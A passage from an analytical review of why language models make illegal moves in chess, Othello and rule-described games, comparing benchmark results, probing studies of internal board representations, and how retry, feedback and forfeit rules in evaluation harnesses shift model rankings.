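As in chess, a longer game gives a model more chances to fail. Errors become more common late in chess games, but this doesn't seem to happen in MindGames, where the failures that ended games came early. There is hardly any evidence on board size. SmolLM2-360M failed almost completely on both the Connect Four and the Othello board, so its results don't show whether board size matters. Lou and colleagues vary the board in some games, but they report how many revisions their checking code needed, not how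 often a model broke the rules.

Hidden information seems to matter only when the player needs it to judge legality. In Colonel Blotto the opponent's troops are secret, but they don't affect whether an allocation is legal, and illegal allocations were rare. In Codenames the spymasters, who see everything, made the recorded errors. The xiangqi results are the best evidence because the game and the models stay the same. When the models saw less, the median loss rate rose from 0.4% to about 22%. Rules that depend on history could cause errors in the same way if the model has to recover a past event from a long log. The attempts to protect eliminated players in Secret Mafia are an example, although they affected only about 5% of games.

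It is harder to say how much unfamiliar rules contribute. The 98% in the invented strategy game is not strong evidence of their effect, because a tiny model did just as badly at Othello, which has been around since the 1970s. A fair test would give the same models a familiar game and an altered version of it, with rules of similar complexity. Complexity varies a great deal even among familiar games. In the formal descriptions that *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) analyses, 19 rules determine how the position changes in Othello, 43 in checkers and 102 in chess.

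Another possible cause is that some rules forbid the move that looks most useful. A Codenames clue should point to certain words on the table, and the clearest clue for a word would be the word itself, which is banned. The ban on training in an occupied city may work similarly, if a model building a larger army keeps returning to the cities it holds. None of these studies tests the idea directly, but it would explain why models break short, simple rules that are written in the prompt.

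## Do models lose track of the board, or misapply the rules?

When a model playing the Codenames spymaster gives a clue that is already on the table, it may have misread the table, misunderstood the rule against such clues, or written the most natural clue. Illegal chess moves have the same three possible explanations. The model may have hallucinated the game state, misapplied a rule, or written a move that often follows similar text. In the third case, the model can state both the position and the rule correctly and still write an illegal move.

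The right remedy depends on the cause. Showing a model the current board should help if it has lost track of the pieces, but it won't help much if the model misapplies the rules.

### One move, three explanations

Suppose a game begins 1. d4 d5 2. Nf3 Nc6, and a model playing White now submits `f1b5`.

```
r . b q k b n r  8
p p p . p p p p  7
. . n . . . . .  6
. . . p . . . .  5
. . . P . . . .  4
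. . . . . N . .  3
P P P . P P P P  2
R N B Q K B . R  1
a b c d e f g h
```

The move is illegal because White's own pawn on e2 stands between the bishop and b5. The model may wrongly represent that pawn as being on e4, where it wouldn't block the bishop, or it may represent the pawn correctly but fail to apply the rule that bishops can't pass through other pieces. It is just as plausible that the model is repeating a familiar sequence. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the most popular openings, White plays Bb5 immediately after Nf3 and Nc6, but both players have already moved their king's pawns by then, and White's pawn move opens the bishop's path.

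Follow-up questions could separate the explanations:

| Cause of the illegal move | What is on e2? | If a white pawn is on e2, where can the bishop on f1 go? | Is `f1b5` legal here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated game state | Nothing, or the wrong piece | Nowhere (correct) | Yes |
| Misapplied rule | A white pawn (correct) | Several squares, including b5 | Yes |
| Habit | A white pawn (correct) | Nowhere (correct) | No (correct) |

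A question about e2 directs the model to that square, and the model may work out something it never worked out while choosing its move. A correct answer therefore shows that the information was available to the model, but not that the model used it to choose the move.

The explanations also predict different patterns over many games. If models lose track of the position, errors should increase with the number of moves they must replay and mostly disappear when the prompt shows the current board. If they misapply the rules, errors should persist even with the board shown and be most common where a rule has many conditions. Habitual errors should be most common in positions that resemble familiar ones. The rise in errors late in chess games fits all three explanations, since late positions have long histories, more checks, and fewer exact precedents.

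### Naming a piece and listing its moves

Liu, He and colleagues (2025), in *ChessArena*, asked models two of these questions about 200 positions. They gave a model the FEN and a square, and asked it to name the piece there and list all its legal moves. Some squares were empty or held a piece of the side not to move, so the correct list was empty. In the table, precision is the share of the listed moves that were legal, and recall is the share of the legal moves that the model listed.

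| Model | Piece named correctly | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.7% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.0% | 89.3% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97.0% | 81.8% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 80.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.0% | 14.1% | 18.8% |

Qwen3-8B, a small model, can't read the board from FEN, which is enough to explain its illegal moves. DeepSeek-V3 seems to misapply the rules instead, since it correctly named 97% of the pieces but missed a quarter of their legal moves.

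That inference is weaker than it looks, because a piece's legal moves depend on many squares besides its own. If a model has an independent 3% chance of misreading each square, it will read ten squares correctly only 74% of the time (0.97^10). Misreading one square usually makes only part of the list of moves wrong, so reading errors could explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

The reasoning models answered both questions almost perfectly. But when Liu and colleagues showed DeepSeek-R1 1,000 positions in FEN and asked for one move in each, without listing the legal moves, it gave a legal move only 82.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 85.5% of the time. If DeepSeek-R1 had listed the legal moves of the piece it was about to move, as accurately as in the first test, it would have caught nearly all of its illegal moves.

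This discrepancy is the best evidence in *ChessArena* that models make illegal moves even when they can read the board and apply the rules. It doesn't prove that habit is the cause, because choosing a move requires attention to the whole board, and a model has many chances to misplace a piece during a long analysis. The legal rate presumably also drops when a reasoning model reaches its 16,384-token limit without giving a move.

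### Playing blindfold

*ChessArena* also has a blindfold mode, in which the model sees only the moves played so far, as a conversation that averages 47 turns. Liu and colleagues used the same 1,000 positions as in the modes with a visible board, so the two columns below are directly comparable. They show how often each model gave a legal move when it had no legal-move list:

| Model | Board shown as FEN | Blindfold |
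|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking (reasoning) | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 66.0% |

All four reasoning models did worse without the board, and two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao, made about half as many legal moves. Liu and colleagues read those two models' replies and found that the models were trying to reconstruct the board and had great difficulty doing so in conversations of more than 90 turns. The reasoning models' illegal moves also came in longer conversations than their legal ones. We would expect both findings if these models lose track of the position.

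The other four models did no worse blindfold, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B-A22B did clearly better. The length of the conversation made little difference to them. Liu and colleagues call some of these models lazy and say that GPT-4.1 mostly continues from the last move in the conversation, which is more like guessing than working out the position. One result supports this account. GPT-4.1 chose one of Stockfish's top three moves in 29.3% of positions with the board in view but only 20.2% blindfold, although its moves were legal just as often. But this share hardly changed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B-A22B.

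Guessing can't be the full explanation either. There are 4,032 ways to pick a starting square and a different target square, and a middlegame position typically has 30 to 40 legal moves, so a random pick would be legal less than 1% of the time. A model that is right 73% of the time must be using a great deal of information about where the pieces are. It may extract that information from the move record without writing any of it down, so the lack of a written reconstruction doesn't show that the model has no picture of the board.

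Liu and colleagues also ran a mode in which the model sees the board but may not write any reasoning before its move. The legal rate was slightly higher without written reasoning for GPT-4.1 (74.0%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (75.2%) and Qwen3-235B-A22B (69.1%), and lower only for DeepSeek-V3.1 (56.3%). If illegal moves were hasty mistakes that a little reasoning would correct, they should have become more common in this mode, so the reasoning the first three models normally write doesn't seem to include an effective check of legality.

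### Rules written as logic

In chess, it is hard to know whether a model is applying the rules or recalling games. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, from February 2026, reports tests in which models received the rules of 35 games in a formal language called GDL. A game state in GDL is a set of facts, such as `(location pacman 5 3)`, and rules derive further facts from them. This rule covers what happens to a square when a piece leaves it:

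```
(<= (next (cell ?u ?v b))
    (does ?player (move ?p ?u ?v ?x ?y)))
```

Terms with a question mark are variables. The rule makes the cell at ?u, ?v blank (b) in the next state if a player moves a piece from there. Other rules define which moves are legal. Any fact that no rule derives is false in the next state, so even an unchanged square needs a rule to carry it over. An ordinary program can compute the correct answers.

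The researchers gave four models four tasks and counted an answer as correct only if every fact or move in it was right. The last column shows the strongest model's results in chess alone:

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 2.5 Pro, chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the state after one move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% | 85% |
| List all legal moves | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% | 15% |
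| Give the state after five moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% | 65% |
| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% | 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an exactly correct list of the legal moves in a chess position only 15% of the time, even though it was given the complete state and so could not have lost track during earlier moves. It updated the position correctly after a given move 85% of the time. This suggests that the rules are the main difficulty.

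The contrast exaggerates the difference, however, because an exact list is a severe test. In a position with 30 legal moves, a model that judges each one correctly with a probability of 94% would get all 30 right only about 16% of the time. The researchers also report the overlap between the model's answer *Y′* and the correct set *Y*:

```
J = |Y ∩ Y′| / |Y ∪ Y′|
```

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.78 on this measure in chess. A model would score about the same if it listed 30 moves, 27 of them legal, in a position with 31 legal moves. The update task is also easier than it looks, since a model can copy the parts of the board that a move doesn't change, which is most of it. Llama 3.3 70B had an overlap of 0.97 on that task in chess, though only 15% of its answers were exactly right. The sample was probably small, because every result for a single game is a multiple of 5%, which suggests 20 tests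 per game. The 15% would then be three correct answers out of 20.

Still, errors were more common in games with complicated rules, as one would expect if models misapply them. Across the 35 games, Gemini 2.5 Pro's success correlated negatively (−0.53) with the maximum depth of the rules that determine the next state, where depth is the number of layers of other rules a rule depends on.

The researchers also describe the mistakes of the two Gemini models. Some of them don't fit neatly into any of the three explanations:

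- The models added rules that were missing. In a game called farmers, the rules omit that a player who buys or grows a new commodity loses the old one. The models applied this restriction anyway, presumably because it makes sense.
- They kept facts that should have disappeared. In some small versions of checkers, no rule carries the unused white squares into the next state, but the models continued to list them.
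- They broke movement rules. In battlebrushes, where players move in four directions, they sometimes proposed diagonal moves. The rule for legal moves depends on a separate definition of adjacent squares, which they may not have followed up.
- They wrote readable facts in the wrong syntax, such as `score(blue, 5)` instead of `(score blue 5)`.

The first two mistakes show how hard it can be to tell a false state from a misapplied rule. A model that retains the white squares has the wrong state because it misapplied the rule for updating it. This error can cause an illegal move several turns later.

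The diagonal moves similarly show that a model can apply a rule correctly in one setting and break it in another. Both Gemini models listed the legal moves in battlebrushes perfectly when given the state and the original rules. They presumably made the diagonal moves when they had to choose several moves in a row and track the state themselves, or when the researchers had renamed the terms in the rules.

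Formatting errors can also look like failures to track the state. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct state after five moves of battlebrushes only 30% of the time. Its average overlap with the correct state was also exactly 0.30, so every answer must have been either perfect or scored zero, and the researchers gave zero to answers they couldn't parse. They also report that the model often wrote the right facts for this game in invalid syntax. Most of the failures were therefore probably answers the researchers couldn't parse, although they attribute the low score to early errors that grow through complex interactions.

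To test how much models rely on familiar words, the researchers renamed the terms in the rules but kept the logic the same, a change that would not affect a program that follows the rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate after five moves fell from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings, 58.3% with numbered placeholders and 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words. The researchers call the decline mild, which is fair for Gemini, but GPT-OSS 120B's rate fell from 38.9% to between 1.4% and 8.3%. Evidently some models depend heavily on what they associate with words like "capture". Unrelated words were the hardest for both models, perhaps because their ordinary meanings interfered.

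### Errors that remain in a strong model

*ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tests models on 3,500 questions, ranging from basic rules to judging a position and choosing the best comment on a move. The 1,100 questions in the basic category include listing every piece on the board, listing every legal move, and giving the exact FEN after up to 15 moves from a given position. GPT-5 with reasoning answered 97% of this category correctly, compared with 79.3% of the whole test. A strong model from 2025 could read a board, apply the rules and track a short series of moves almost without error when that was all it had to do.

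It did make such errors while working on harder problems. Wen and colleagues read GPT-5's wrong answers and found four recurrent types:

- It misread the board, for example by misplacing a knight or inventing a piece, which sometimes led to an illegal move.
- It reasoned incorrectly about which moves were legal.
- It analysed the position soundly but then chose the wrong move.
- It claimed that a problem had no answer when it had one.

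A single model can thus both hallucinate a position and misapply the rules. Wen and colleagues don't say how common each type of error was. In some cases, the model analysed the position soundly and then chose the wrong move. These cases come closest to showing habit at work, but the paper describes the moves as inferior, not illegal, so they are poor evidence that habit produces illegal moves.

Wen and colleagues also added a list of all the pieces and their squares to the questions, so that models no longer had to read the board from FEN. Claude 3.5 Haiku's overall score rose from 14.5% to 23.5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%, which they take as a sign of how severe board hallucination is. Part of the gain may be artificial, because one of the 50 tasks asks for exactly this list. If Wen and colleagues left that task in, the added text contains the answers to 100 of the 3,500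 questions, which could account for up to 2.9 percentage points. The rest of the gain suggests that these two models often misread positions. But both still failed on more than two thirds of the questions, most of which require more than reading the board.

### Positions that can't occur

Another way to test a model's understanding of the board is to show it an impossible position. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate 500 illegal positions, such as ones with a missing king or a pawn on the first rank. The prompt gave examples of such violations and told the models to check for them and to reject illegal positions instead of evaluating them.

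Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0% of the positions and GPT-5.1 rejected 90.0%. The lowest rates were 55.6% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 44.2% for DeepSeek Chat. The first version of the paper reported 411 rejections for another model, Kimi K2 Turbo. The revised version reports 370 rejections and 41 failed calls, so the earlier figure had evidently included calls that returned no answer.

In one of the positions, White has a pawn on g1. White's pawns start on the second rank and only move forward, so this can't happen in a game. DeepSeek Chat evaluated the position at +10,000 centipawns, a completely winning score for White. Grok 4.1 Fast gave +950, GPT-5.1 gave +250 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 0. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash objected to the pawn. The call to Kimi K2 Turbo failed.

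Each of the four models with numerical answers could have misread the FEN, or it could have represented the pawn on g1 correctly and not checked whether the position could arise in a game. We can't tell which from the number alone. Stockfish represents every piece exactly, and it also returned a number for this position, +511, because it doesn't make that check before evaluating. High rejection rates are also hard to interpret because, as Song and colleagues point out, they could come from a filter that the provider runs separately from the model.

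Song and colleagues' experiment with rotated boards provides better evidence of hallucinated positions. They took 500 legal positions without pawns and rotated each board by 180 degrees, which keeps the position legal. The six models declined to evaluate 355 of 3,000 cases before the rotation and 1,367 after it. In most of the refusals after rotation, they called the position illegal, often claiming that one side had two kings. In some messages, they placed kings on squares where there were none. An objection to a nonexistent second king is much more informative than a numerical evaluation because it describes a false position.

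Even these messages need some caution, because the prompt gave "multiple kings of the same color" as its first example of an illegal position. A model may have repeated that example when a board looked strange. The positions were strange because Song and colleagues created them by playing random moves and removing the pawns. Song and colleagues suggest that models have learned to read FEN in its usual form, with Black's pieces at the start of the text and White's at the end, and that the rotated version is unfamiliar. If so, a model's ability to read a board may depend on how ordinary the position looks.

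### Boards inside small networks

All of these tests rely on what a model writes. Researchers can also look for a representation of the board in the numbers a network computes as it reads the moves. The best-known work of this kind used small models trained only on game records.

In 2021, Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues trained such models on chess games in UCI notation. They gave a model the moves of a game and the starting square of the next move, such as `g1`, and checked which destination square it predicted. Whether a destination is legal depends on which piece is on g1 and what stands in its way. With enough training games, the models usually completed the move legally without being given the rules or a board. The models did considerably worse when the researchers limited how much of the earlier game they could use. The remaining errors included moves through another piece, like the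 bishop move to b5.

Kenneth Li and colleagues looked inside a network in 2022. They trained a model known as Othello-GPT on millions of random legal Othello games, written only as lists of moves, and its top prediction was almost always legal. To find out whether it represented the board, they used probes. A probe is a small classifier that receives the network's internal activations, a list of numbers *h*, and has to predict what is on a given square *s*. In its simplest, linear form, it learns a set of weights W for each square:

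```
p(contents of s) = softmax(W_s · h)
```

If a probe correctly predicts a square's state from the model's activations in new games, the activations must contain that information. Li and colleagues needed a probe slightly more complex than a linear one, but in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that a linear probe works well if it distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white.

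A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations so that the probe would read a different disc on a square, and the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board. Adam Karvonen reported similar results for chess in 2024. He trained a 50-million-parameter model to predict PGN game records one character at a time. Over 99% of its moves were legal, and linear probes identified the contents of about 99% of the squares. After he erased a piece from the model's internal board, most of its moves were legal in the changed position.

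Later work raised doubts about how complete these boards are. A reading that is 99% accurate on each square, like Karvonen's, would get all 64 right only 53% of the time if errors were independent, and more often if they clustered.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether models allow the same continuations after two different move sequences that lead to the same Othello position, as a model that tracks the board correctly should. A model trained on random games mostly passed, while one trained on championship games mostly failed, even though its next move was nearly always legal. The same year, a group including Karvonen found signs that Othello-GPT works out the board from many separate rules of thumb, each covering a small part of it. Such a collection can be accurate in most positions and still fail in unusual ones.

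These experiments do show that predicting moves from text can produce a usable representation of the board, without a separate component to store it. A chat model could therefore, in principle, have one too, which would help explain how GPT-4.1 can make mostly legal moves blindfold without writing the position down.

The small-model studies don't show that chat models have an internal board, or that any such board is accurate. The small models were trained almost entirely on complete game records in a single notation. Game records make up only a small part of a chat model's training text, and at test time it may have to work from FEN, a drawing or a long conversation. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* likewise distinguishes internal boards that develop through extensive training on one game from the ability to simulate many games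 from their rules. Outside researchers can't probe models they reach only through a provider's interface, so Song and colleagues could not test their explanation of the rotation errors.

On a chat model with public weights, however, researchers could use a probe when the model makes an illegal move. If the probe showed a white pawn on e2 while the model was writing `f1b5`, and editing the activations confirmed that the model used this information, the model probably had not lost track of the position. It would have misapplied the rule or moved out of habit, and researchers could not tell which from the probe.

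## What happens after an illegal move: retry, feedback or forfeit?

When a harness rejects a move, the game stops until the model supplies a legal one or the harness intervenes. Benchmark designers must decide how many attempts a model gets, what the error message contains, and what happens if every attempt fails. These rules can move a model 20 places in a ranking without any change in its play.

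### The rules in use

The table counts the first try as an attempt, so three retries make four attempts. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), one of the benchmarks in the table, tests planning and social reasoning, and includes tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess.

| Benchmark | Attempts | What the model is told | If every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, chess | 4 per move | The move was not legal | Loses the game |
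| The same, poker | 2 per action | Minimal feedback | Checks if possible, otherwise folds |
| The same, Werewolf | Several (number not given) | Minimal feedback | Forfeits the turn |
| Kolasani and colleagues, chess | 3, within 10 exchanges per move | The rejected move and the position in FEN | Loses the game |
| Liu and colleagues, chess | 6 per move | An instruction to correct the move | Loses the game |
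| *SPIN-Bench*, three board games | 10 per turn | All legal moves, at every turn | Loses the game |
| TextArena, usual setting | 2 | The reason for the rejection | Usually loses the game |
| *Legal Is Not Good*, strategy game | 1 | No chance to correct the move | Ends the turn |

Most of these limits reset each turn. In Game Arena, a model that finds a legal move on its third retry gets three more retries on its next turn, so it can make dozens of illegal moves in a game and still win.

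At least one public chess leaderboard is stricter. It gives one retry and treats a second illegal move as a forfeit, citing FIDE's rules. Under FIDE's Laws of Chess, a player's second illegal move does lose the game, or draws it if the opponent could not possibly give checkmate, but the two illegal moves can come at any point in the game. After the first, the arbiter restores the position and gives the opponent two extra minutes, and the offender must move the same piece if it has a legal move. An illegal move counts only once the player presses the clock, so a player who notices the error before then avoids the penalty. A reasoning model that rejects an illegal move in its chain of thought avoids a penalty in a similar way.

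FIDE's rule would be severe for many language models. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of being illegal, a player will make at least two illegal moves in about 6% of 40-move games. The two Gemini models that led Game Arena averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, so fewer than one in ten of their games can have included two or more. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than five retries per game and would probably have lost most of their games under FIDE's rule.

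### How much a retry should help

Suppose that a model's first attempt is illegal with probability *p*, and that the harness allows *k* retries. If every retry is an independent attempt with the same error rate, the chance that the model fails on a turn is:

```
P(all attempts fail) = p^(k+1)
```

With *p* = 1% and three retries, this is one in 100 million, or about one forfeit in 2.5 million games of 40 moves.

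That figure is far too optimistic if a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Let *r* be the probability that a retry fails when all earlier attempts on that turn have failed. The formula becomes:

```
P(all attempts fail) = p × r^k
```

If *r* is one half, the model fails on 0.125% of its turns and forfeits about 5% of its 40-move games. This table gives the share of 40-move games forfeited when 1% of first attempts are illegal:

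| Retries per turn | Retries fail independently (1%) | Half of retries fail | 90% of retries fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 18% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.00004% | 5% | 25% |
| 5 | practically 0% | 1% | 21% |
| 9 | practically 0% | 0.1% | 14% |

The value of extra retries depends almost entirely on *r*. A model that keeps reasoning from the same incorrect board position gains little even from nine retries.

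Retries can fail often even if the model has no memory of its earlier attempts. Suppose the model never errs in 98% of positions, and each attempt in the other 2% has a 50% chance of being illegal. The overall error rate is still 1%, but the chance of four failures in a row is 2% × 0.5^4, or 0.125%. A first failure is evidence that the position is hard, and the retry is in the same position. The formula for independent retries therefore gives too low a figure whenever some positions are harder than others, as they are in chess.

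### How often retries succeed

Doerschuk-Tiberi et al. and Kolasani et al. count failures but do not report the share of retries that succeed. The retry rules imply a minimum for games that end without a forfeit. Game Arena chess allows three retries per turn, so in such a game every faulty turn was fixed within three retries, and at least a third of the retries succeeded. This includes the games in which a weak model needed ten or more retries in total. LLM Chess allows only two retries, so the minimum is half.

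These limits don't cover forfeited games, where every retry on the last turn failed. Kimi K2's four quick forfeits in August 2025 suggest that *r* can be very high for some models once they leave familiar positions.

Models sometimes correct themselves after failing to give a legal move. Liu and colleagues collected 652 such cases from their games to use as training data. But they don't report how many times a model failed again, so the success rate can't be calculated.

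In *SPIN-Bench*, almost no model lost a game by making ten illegal moves in a row. *SPIN-Bench* argues that a model with many illegal moves per turn but few such losses is good at correcting itself. I don't think that follows, because with ten attempts, a model could get the same result by simply drawing another reply each time. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of being illegal, all ten would fail on only about 0.1% of turns.

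### What the error message contains

An error message can indicate that the move was illegal, give the reason, show the position, or list the legal moves. Each of these helps with different errors.

A bare rejection rules out one move and leaves the model to find its own mistake. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues chose this approach so that a model has to recover through its own reasoning. Their harness doesn't identify pinned pieces or attacked squares. It also sends the same message after a badly formatted reply, so a model that wrote a legal move in the wrong format is told that the move was illegal. The model may then abandon a good move when it only needed to rewrite it.

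A reason such as "that column is already full" gives the model more information than a bare rejection, because it corrects one fact about the board or one rule. In chess, a message that the king would be in check should help a model that overlooked an attacking piece. It would help less if the model was wrong about where several pieces were.

An error message that includes the current position can correct everything a model has wrong about the board. This is clearest in LLM Chess, where the FEN in the error message gives the full position even to a model that never asked for the board. In Game Arena, the prompt already includes the FEN, so repeating it would add no information.

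In some experiments, Kolasani and colleagues compared several ways of showing the board, but the error message after an illegal move always included the FEN. A model that couldn't read the drawn board could still use the FEN to recover on its second attempt, which probably made the differences between formats look smaller than they are.

The same feature could help separate the causes of illegal moves. If a model makes them mostly because it has the position wrong, rather than because it misapplies the rules, its second attempt, made with the FEN in view, should be legal much more often than its first. Testing this would require error rates for each attempt, which Kolasani and colleagues don't report.

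### An experiment on feedback

No experiment seems to compare all four kinds of message in large, current models. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* compares several messages in eight small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The games are Connect Four, Othello and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a room.

The experiment measures whether a record of a failed move makes the model less likely to choose it again. The researcher took a correct move, altered it (for example, by changing the column) and kept the result if it failed. He then compared the probability of this move before and after the conversation included the move and the error message:

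```
G = log p(failed move | game so far)
  − log p(failed move | game so far + failed move + error message)
```

A positive G means the feedback works. G averaged −1.38 per token, so the record made each token of a failed move about four times as likely on average.

Nearly all of the effect came from having the move in the text. With a neutral reply, "Move received", the move's log-probability rose by 1.34 per token, and replacing that reply with the error message changed the figure by only 0.04. On average, these models copied the move and made almost no use of the error message.

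The average makes the overall result look too negative. The effect was clear in only four of the eight models, and one of these, Qwen3-0.6B, had a G of −5.45. Excluding it roughly halves the simple average across models. In Llama-3.2-1B, feedback worked as intended.

Most of the altered moves were also ones the model would not have played, whereas a real harness sends an error message about a move the model chose. When the model was likely to play the failed move, the record made that move less likely. But the model still repeated 38% of these moves when it always picked the most probable token. For these models, *r* could well be above 38%, because a retry can also fail with a different illegal move.

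The experiment also tested several changes to the harness:

- An instruction not to repeat failed moves had no effect.
- A clean retry, which deletes the failed attempt and asks again, led to the most repetition.
- A description of the error that left out the move itself removed most of the copying effect on average, though not in every model.
- Banning the failed move during decoding stopped exact repeats, but the models still made other illegal moves.

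The result of a clean retry depends on how the model picks its tokens. If it always takes the most probable one, the same prompt must produce the same illegal move. At a higher temperature, the model samples again and may well produce a legal move.

It is unclear how much of this applies to larger models. In one family, OLMo 2 1B, the copying effect was present before instruction training and mostly disappeared after training on preferences between answers. Large chat models usually go through similar training, so they may copy less. Still, leaving the rejected move out of the error message takes no extra effort, and its effect on these models would be easy to test.

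### When the harness moves for the model

Some harnesses replace an illegal move with a default action instead of ending the game, so the penalty depends on the default. In Game Arena's poker, the model loses no chips if the default is a check, which may even be the right play, but it loses whatever it has put into the pot if the default is a fold.

Ending the turn is a much harsher default in the strategy game of *Legal Is Not Good*, where a player needs several actions per turn to build an army and capture cities. The random player averaged 2.8 actions before ending its turn. The Llama model that answered in free text made only 60 valid decisions in 100 games, so its defeats are almost no evidence of how well it would play if it could submit legal moves. The turn also ends if a model takes longer than 60 seconds to reply, so a model can lose a turn because of a slow connection.

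Another option is to play a random legal move. When the blogger Dynomight tested OpenAI's models at chess in 2024, his program asked for a move up to ten times and, if none was legal, picked a legal one at random. This keeps the game going and does little harm if it happens rarely, but if it happens often, the result mostly reflects the random moves.

Replacing illegal moves with random ones could inflate a model's score. In LLM Chess, where the opponent plays at random, a model that never produced a legal move would score 0%. If the harness replaced all its moves with random ones, the same model would score about 50% and rank above GPT-4, which scored 45.5% and finished all its games without an instruction-following error.

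### Strict or lenient rules?

The argument for strict rules is that making legal moves is part of the task. A model operating software may not get four attempts, and an invalid command can do damage before anyone rejects it. Retries also cost money. A model that needs ten retries in a 40-move game writes a quarter more replies, each of which may contain thousands of tokens. A generous retry limit also lets a model use the harness to check whether its moves are legal.

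Strict rules can make very different models look the same. In LLM Chess, 35 models scored exactly 0%, so we can't tell from their scores which of them understood chess best. Kolasani and colleagues let models ask for the legal moves partly to avoid such a cluster at the bottom. Forfeits also distort the winner's rating. When o3 beat Kimi K2 by four forfeits, it got full credit for games that hardly tested its chess.

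A benchmark can avoid much of this conflict by allowing retries and publishing the number of errors next to the playing strength, as Game Arena does for chess. Readers can then judge reliability and skill separately. With a single score, the designer has to decide how much to penalize an illegal move relative to a lost game.

### One ranking under two rules

The results of Kolasani and colleagues can be used to show how much the choice matters. Their score is the share of games won plus half the share drawn, with every instruction-following error counted as a loss. Dividing a model's score by the share of games it finished without such an error gives its score in those games alone. These are the two scores for seven of the 44 models, with each model's rank in brackets:

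| Model | Games lost to instruction-following errors | Published score | Score in finished games only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (low) | 0% | 78.7% (7th) | 78.7% (7th) |
| o4-mini (low) | 0% | 70.9% (8th) | 70.9% (11th) |
| o1-preview | 10% | 68.3% (9th) | 75.9% (10th) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 30% | 53.0% (13th) | 76.1% (9th) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 0% | 62.2% (11th) | 62.2% (14th) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 58% | 32.3% (28th) | 76.9% (8th) |
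| DeepSeek-V3 (0324) | 91% | 5.6% (38th) | 62.5% (13th) |

DeepSeek R1 rises from 28th place to 8th. Under the published rule, it ranks below GPT-4, which drew 30 of its 33 games against the random player and won none. DeepSeek R1 won seven of the games it finished and drew six. The errors also include unreadable replies and turns where the model ran out of exchanges, so illegal moves alone don't explain the change.

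Ignoring unfinished games is too lenient, however. DeepSeek-V3 finished only four of its 45 games, yet it then ranks above Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, which finished all 37 of its games. The finished games are also a biased sample, because a model that risks an error on every turn is more likely to complete a short game than a long one. Its short games tend to be wins, while many draws last the full 100 moves. DeepSeek R1's 76.9% is therefore probably too high, and with only 13 games it has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

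In another experiment, Kolasani and colleagues combined DeepSeek R1 with versions of GPT-4.1 that were better at following instructions, and had one of these choose the final reply. The combination finished every game and scored 62.9%, which would put it in 11th place. This suggests that the strict rule hid a good deal of DeepSeek R1's skill, although the GPT-4.1 models may have changed the quality of the moves as well as their format.

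How timeouts are scored can also reverse a ranking. Against the weakest setting of the chess engine Dragon 1, o4-mini scored 61.1% at its high reasoning setting and 53.8% at medium. The high setting's score covers 27 games and leaves out six that ended in a timeout, although Kolasani and colleagues state that they counted timeouts as losses in this round. Counting those six as losses lowers the score to 50.0%, below the medium setting's.

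## Does it help to show the model the board and its legal moves?

A harness can let a model retry after an illegal move, but it can also try to prevent illegal moves by giving the model more information at the start of its turn. The most direct help is a list of the legal moves, which removes nearly all illegal moves for most models and usually improves their results. However, weak players still don't play well with the list, and a few models solve fewer chess problems when they have it.

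### Four kinds of information

Liu and colleagues use this position as an example, with White to move:

```
r n b q k b n r  8
p p . . p p p p  7
. . . p . . . .  6
. . . . . . . .  5
. . . p P . . .  4
. . . . . N . .  3
P P P . . P P P  2
R N B Q K B . R  1
a b c d e f g h
```

A prompt can present it in four ways, which leave the model with different amounts of work:

| The prompt contains | In this position | What the model still has to do |
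|---|---|---|
| Move history | `1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 d6 3. d4 cxd4` | Replay the game to find the pieces, then apply the rules |
| Drawn board | The drawing above | Apply the rules, without knowing the castling and en passant rights |
| FEN | `rnbqkbnr/pp2pppp/3p4/8/3pP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4` | Unpack the rows into squares, then apply the rules |
| Legal-move list | `f3g5`, `f3e5`, `f3h4`, `f3d4` and 33 others | Choose a move |

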